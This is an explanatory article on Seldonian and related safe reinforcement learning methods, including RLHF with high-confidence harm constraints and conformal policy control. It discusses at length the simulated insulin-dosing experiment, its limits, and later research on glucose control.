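*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to machines that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, such as warehouse robots running different software. The researchers work at the University of Verona and the Technical University of Crete, and neither Castro da Silva nor Thomas was involved. Their algorithm starts with a list of ready-made policies and tests each one at δ divided by the number of policies, so that the combined probability of error stays within δ. It then chooses the passing policy with the highest estimated return.

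In a simple coordination game, the algorithm never returned a policy that violated the constraint, while a method that considered only the estimated reward did so in 10 to 25 per cent of cases. In a two-player version of blackjack, the algorithm needed at least 5,000 histories to return policies regularly. With very few histories, the t-test version occasionally returned a bad policy, but the version with the stricter bound did not. In a foraging game with more than 31,000 combinations of situation and action, the t-test version returned an acceptable policy about 75 per cent of the time with 10,000 histories, and never returned a bad one. For the two larger games, the researchers confined their estimates to a plausible range, which reduces variance but can introduce bias.

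Thomas and Niekum worked with other researchers, but not Castro da Silva, to apply the safety test to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. In this paper, one learned model scores how helpful each response is and another scores how harmful it is. The algorithm maximises helpfulness under a deliberately pessimistic limit on harm, then tests the trained model on held-out prompts. If the upper bound on average harm is too high, the algorithm returns No Solution Found.

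The team ran 30 trials on a small language model with δ at 0.1. Every candidate passed the test, and none proved unsafe on a large separate set of prompts. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, 30 independent trials would all succeed about 4 per cent of the time, but these trials resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 compared responses from this method with those from Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the guarantee. It judged this method's responses more helpful in 55 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent, and more harmless in 46 per cent and less harmless in 29 per cent.

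The guarantee applies to the harm model's score, so it is only as good as the model's accuracy in scoring harm. It is quasi-Seldonian because it relies on a t-test. It also assumes that users will send the same range of prompts as in the data, which may not hold if people learn to rephrase harmful requests.

### Policies trained by someone else

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) argue that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate one trained by a third party. Their method starts with a policy known to be safe and an optimised policy from any source. It caps the optimised policy's probability of taking each action at a multiple of the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A lower multiple brings the result closer to the safe policy. The method uses the safe policy's data to choose the highest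 multiple that keeps the estimated risk within the user's limit, so a policy too risky to use as it stands can still be useful in a restrained form.

In a test modelled on designing biological molecules, more than 80 per cent of the proposals soon became unusable without this control. The method kept the share of unusable proposals within the chosen limit, and moderate limits led to slightly better designs.

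The objection is valid for the usual safety test, which passes or fails a candidate policy without changing it. But the test can also certify policies produced by other algorithms. Thomas and colleagues noted in 2015 that any method that learns from a fixed set of data could supply the candidate, and Zorzi and colleagues tested policies already trained by a standard deep learning algorithm.

A Seldonian algorithm could also regulate such a policy with the mixing formula from 2015. If an outside policy chose B 90 per cent of the time and the current one 20 per cent, an equal mixture would choose it 55 per cent of the time. The algorithm could select the proportion on the training set and submit the mixture to the safety test. This would satisfy the Seldonian definition, which does not restrict where a policy comes from, so the limitation lies in existing algorithms and not in the framework.

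Conformal policy control limits the average risk over the data it might have received, while a Seldonian algorithm limits how often the risk exceeds the user's limit. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, and a method produces a policy with a 1 per cent risk nine times out of ten and a 41 per cent risk the tenth time. Its average risk is 5 per cent, which meets the first standard, but it exceeds the limit too often for a Seldonian algorithm with δ at 0.05. That Seldonian algorithm, however, may return a policy with any level of risk in up to 5 per cent of runs. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that neither guarantee is always better. Their guarantee also allows some extra risk if a single data point can greatly change the chosen cap, and in practice they have to approximate the weights that their theorem requires.

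## The insulin-dosing experiment

The 2015 algorithms protected only the expected return. In 2019 Thomas and colleagues presented a reinforcement learning algorithm that lets the user forbid an increase in any bad outcome the user can recognise. Thomas and Brunskill led experiments testing it on insulin dosing for a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. In 200 trials the algorithm never made low blood sugar more common, while the same method without the constraint often did. No Seldonian dosing method appears to have reached patients.

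### Why low blood sugar needs its own constraint

The behavioural constraint compares the new policy with the current one:

g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ]

Here θ₀ is the current policy, θ is the new one and H is a history. The user defines r′, a return separate from the main one, so that −r′(H) measures how undesirable a history is. The simplest choice is to set r′ to −1 for a day with a bad outcome and 0 for any other day. If 3 per cent of days have a bad outcome under the current policy and 5 per cent would under the new one, g is −0.03 − (−0.05) = 0.02, which is above zero, so the new policy is unacceptable.

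This constraint only requires that a new policy be no worse than the current one. In the 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues describe a variant that caps the probability of a bad outcome at a fixed level, regardless of how the current policy performs.

The main return in the experiment already penalised low blood sugar. It averaged a penalty over every minute of the day, based on how far blood sugar was from a target of 108 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). For a reading b, the penalty was

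(b − 108)² / 1623 below the target, and (b − 108)² / 3246 above it.

A low reading therefore carried twice the penalty of a high one at the same distance from the target. But dangerous lows are much closer to the target than dangerous highs, so a minute at 70, the threshold for hypoglycaemia, carried a smaller penalty (0.89) than a minute at 180, the threshold for high blood sugar (1.60). A policy that removed an hour at 180 could add an hour and three-quarters at 70 and still improve the return. Few doctors would accept that exchange, since severe hypoglycaemia can triple a person's risk of dying within five years.

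A heavier penalty would change the trade-off, but it would bring back the problem of choosing λ, and an algorithm with little data could still pick a worse policy by chance. Thomas and colleagues therefore put low blood sugar in a separate constraint. Their r′ kept only the part of the penalty for readings below 108.

### The dose and the simulated patient

A *bolus calculator* tells a person with diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal. The one in the experiment used a standard formula:

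dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. CF is the drop in blood sugar, in mg/dL, that one unit produces. The 2019 supplement mistakenly inverts the unit of CF. Both vary from person to person, and smaller values of CR and CF mean larger doses.

If someone with a blood sugar of 158 is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, a CR of 10 and a CF of 12.5 give a dose of 50/12.5 + 60/10 = 10 units. A CR of 8.5 and a CF of 10 give about 12 units. For the simulated adult, the first pair of settings was close to the best available, and the second caused frequent hypoglycaemia.

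The patient was adult 3 in T1DMS, a simulator of human metabolism that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for early tests of diabetes treatments. Each simulated day was one history, with three meals of random size at random times. The dose of basal insulin, which controls blood sugar between meals, stayed constant. Much of the design came from a 2014 master's thesis by M. Bastani at the University of Alberta.

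An imagined doctor specified a range for each setting, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, and the current policy drew a new pair at random from those ranges every day. With records of only one pair, the algorithm could not have evaluated any other. The ranges included both good and dangerous settings, which were hard to tell apart because the results varied so much from day to day. To map the average return over a wide range of settings, the researchers simulated 44,000 days, or about 120 years, of one person's life.

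### Choosing among 27 candidates

If CR and CF are the sides of a rectangle, each candidate policy was a smaller rectangle inside the doctor's, with a quarter of its area. A candidate drew its daily settings only from its own rectangle. The researchers fixed 27 of these in advance, of various shapes and positions, and set δ at 0.05. The algorithm then took four steps:

1. Compute an upper bound on the current policy's average r′, using all the days.
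2. Compute a lower bound on each candidate's average r′ by importance sampling.
3. Discard every candidate whose lower bound is below the current policy's upper bound.
4. Return the remaining candidate with the highest estimated return, or NSF if none remains.

Importance sampling is unusually simple here because the policy makes only one random choice a day, which avoids the long product of ratios behind the curse of horizon. The algorithm used a version designed for candidates that cover only part of the current policy's range. With uniform draws, this version gives a weight of 1 to every day whose settings fall inside a candidate's rectangle and excludes the rest. In its basic form, the estimate is the average over those days, about 45 out of 180.

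All the candidates share the same data, so the algorithm has to allow for 28 chances of error, one for each candidate and one for the current policy. It computes each bound at δ/(l + 1), where l is the number of candidates. Here that is 0.05/28, or about 0.0018, so the 28 probabilities of error add up to no more than 0.05. This correction means the algorithm does not have to reserve data for a separate safety test, but it makes the margin on each bound about 1.8 times as wide as a single test at 0.05 would need in a large sample.

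An invented example shows how strict this is. Suppose the current policy's r′ averages −0.05 over 180 days, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Its upper bound is about −0.037. One candidate averages −0.01 over 45 days, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its lower bound is about −0.019, so it passes. Another candidate averages −0.03 over its 45 days, with a standard deviation of 0.04. It looks safer than the current policy, but the algorithm discards it because its lower bound, about −0.048, is below the current policy's upper bound.

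The algorithm is quasi-Seldonian because its bounds come from the t-test. The 2015 check of the t-test is less reassuring here because those samples had a long upper tail, and missing the rare high values makes a lower bound too cautious. In this experiment, r′ is never above zero and its long tail consists of very bad days. A sample that misses those days can make a candidate's lower bound too high, which can make an unsafe candidate look safe.

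The method suits a user with a modest number of ideas to test. A freer search can overfit, as happened in the Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a later tutorial based on a different simulator. When its developers let the algorithm choose a rectangle of any size, it shrank the rectangle until only a few days remained inside. They eventually fixed the area at a third of the doctor's range.

### Results over 200 trials

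Thomas and colleagues compared the algorithm with the same method minus the constraint, which simply returned whichever of the 27 candidates had the highest estimated return. They ran both 200 times, with between 5 and 365 days of data:

| | Without the constraint | Quasi-Seldonian |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the policy | Always | Sometimes from about 30 days, frequently from about 75, always by about 180 |
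| Made low blood sugar more common | Often with little data, in under 5 per cent of trials from about 75 days | Never |

These figures come from the 2019 paper. The 2017 preprint reports a slower start, with frequent changes only after 100 to 150 days.

The quasi-Seldonian algorithm also never lowered the expected return, although the constraint did not require this. It had no failures in 200 trials, which is good evidence that its true failure rate for a given amount of data is below about 1.5 per cent. With very little data, though, it was safe mainly because it made no changes.

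The unconstrained method became reasonably safe at about the same time as the quasi-Seldonian one began to change the policy regularly. Thomas and colleagues take this to mean that the guarantee has little downside, which is fair for this patient. It also means that most of the harm the constraint prevented would have occurred in the first 75 days. But a doctor using the unconstrained method could not know when it had become safe, because the 75-day figure comes from repeating the experiment 200 times and a real patient provides only one set of records.

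Both methods used a *control variate* to reduce the variance of their estimates. The researchers used a second simulated patient, similar to adult 3, to predict the results. Subtracting a prediction from each result and adding back the average prediction removes some of the noise. The second patient's best settings would have caused adult 3 frequent hypoglycaemia, but the two patients were similar enough for the predictions to reduce the variance.

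Thomas and colleagues report in the preprint that, without the control variate, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes made low blood sugar more common, though with a probability well below 5 per cent. The guarantee therefore held, but the perfect record depended on a fairly good model of the patient.

### Other constraints and other simulated adults

Under the current policy, the simulated adult spent about 1 per cent of the day, or 15 minutes, in hypoglycaemia. The new policies reduced this time, but with this patient and these ranges, doing so increased the time spent with high blood sugar. The algorithm had no instruction to limit high blood sugar, so Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other definitions of r′, using 32 trials for each.

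The first counted only the time spent at or below 70 mg/dL. The algorithm needed more data, probably because most minutes of the day now contributed nothing to r′. Its failure rate stayed well below 5 per cent.

Another definition forbade any increase in the time spent at or above 180 mg/dL, and the algorithm returned NSF in every trial. Thomas and colleagues call this ideal, because each of the 27 candidates would have either broken the constraint or lowered the expected return. But the algorithm checks only the constraint and returns the best candidate that passes, even if its return is lower than the current policy's. With more data, it might have accepted a policy that reduced high blood sugar by giving too much insulin. To prevent this, a user can add a second constraint.

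The third definition used the main return, as the 2015 algorithms had. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm changed the policy only when the change improved the return, while the unconstrained algorithm sometimes lowered the return.

When the doctor's ranges were wider and worse (20 to 30 for CR and 5 to 10 for CF), the algorithm reduced both high and low blood sugar, so reducing one did not always worsen the other.

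The researchers also ran all four constraints on each of the simulator's ten adults. They kept the original ranges, which suited some patients badly. The failure rate was well below 5 per cent in every case. Each result comes from only 32 trials and is weak evidence by itself, but the consistency across ten patients and four constraints is more convincing.

### From the simulator to a clinic

Thomas and colleagues state that neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use. The simulator is imperfect, and the dosing formula omits physical activity and insulin still active from earlier injections. They recommend more realistic simulations before any clinical application. They did not compare their algorithm with the conventional controllers already used in insulin pumps, so the experiment shows the effect of adding a constraint but not whether the resulting treatment is better than existing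 ones. They see the two approaches as complementary, since a Seldonian algorithm could tune a conventional controller for an individual patient.

That focus on one patient is a strength because the guarantee applies to the individual who supplied the data. Trials of bolus calculators usually show that a new calculator is better on average over a group, which can hide harm to some patients.

The guarantee is still about that person's average day, and only relative to the current policy. A patient whose current treatment causes frequent hypoglycaemia could receive a new policy that causes nearly as much. The guarantee also depends on the choice of r′. If r′ counts minutes below 70, ten minutes at 40 count the same as ten minutes at 65.

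Thomas and colleagues argue that the doctor's ranges didn't make the algorithm safe, because the unconstrained method had the same ranges and still did harm. This is correct but incomplete, because the ranges do limit how bad any policy can be.

The ranges also make the current policy easy to beat. It drew settings at random from the whole rectangle, including the dangerous corner, whereas a real doctor would normally prescribe a single pair. The middle of the CR range is 9.75, close to the best value of about 10, so a policy can improve on the random draws and still be worse than the doctor's best guess. The random draws are also risky, because a real patient would have to spend weeks or months on varying settings, some of them harmful, before the algorithm had enough data. δ limits only the risk of changing the policy afterwards.

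### Recent work on glucose control

Most recent research on safe reinforcement learning for diabetes takes other approaches. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a simulator called GlucoSim and tested eight algorithms that limit an expected cost during training. They trained each policy on one simulated patient and then tried it on others. One algorithm did badly on both the training patient and the unseen patients. The other seven kept the training patient's blood sugar between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 83 to 89 per cent of the time, but this fell to 74 to 78 per cent on unseen patients.

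The result also matters for Seldonian dosing, although none of the eight is Seldonian. A policy that is safe for one patient may not be safe for another, so a clinic could not certify a policy on one patient's records and then use it to treat someone else. Each patient would have to supply their own data, which took months in the 2019 experiment.

Kwon and colleagues propose a *shield*, a program that checks each action before the patient receives it. The shield predicts blood sugar over the next two hours, adjusting to the patient's recent history, and makes the policy less likely to choose actions that would lead to unsafe levels. In simulated type 1 diabetes, it increased time in range by 3 to 8 percentage points for six of the eight algorithms and made almost no difference for the other two. For type 2 patients with a pump, the largest gain was 14 points. For type 2 patients without one,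 it made blood sugar more variable under three of the algorithms.

The shield's probabilistic guarantee against hypoglycaemia holds only if its predictions are accurate enough, and an unannounced meal or acute stress could make them wrong. The shield also suspends its predictive check when blood sugar is between 60 and 80, because small errors in that range made it over-react. It can stop a single dangerous dose, which a Seldonian test cannot do because its guarantee is about averages. The Seldonian test, however, does not depend on an accurate forecast. A clinic could in principle use both by running the safety test on the shielded policy.

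*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes a similar safeguard, which reduces or rejects a dose when the forecast is too risky or uncertain. In the same family of simulators that Thomas and colleagues used, it reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia by more than 60 per cent compared with other controllers.

Other reinforcement learning systems have come closer to clinical use. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* presents an algorithm that learned from the records of 5,228 patients. Its estimated performance on other patients' records was better than the clinicians'. The system in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* guided treatment for 16 people. Their average blood sugar fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL with no severe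 hypoglycaemia, but the trial had no control group.

Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched the literature up to July 2026 and found seven randomised trials of AI-assisted dosing more broadly. None showed an increase in severe hypoglycaemia, though most were small and short. In one, hospital patients whose doses came from a machine learning system spent 76 per cent of the time in the target glucose range, against 74 per cent for patients treated by senior endocrinologists.

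Seldonian dosing has no comparable record. The Seldonian Toolkit still describes its version as a proof of concept that only a medical team with ethical approval should take further. It also warns people with diabetes not to use this version to adjust their own treatment.
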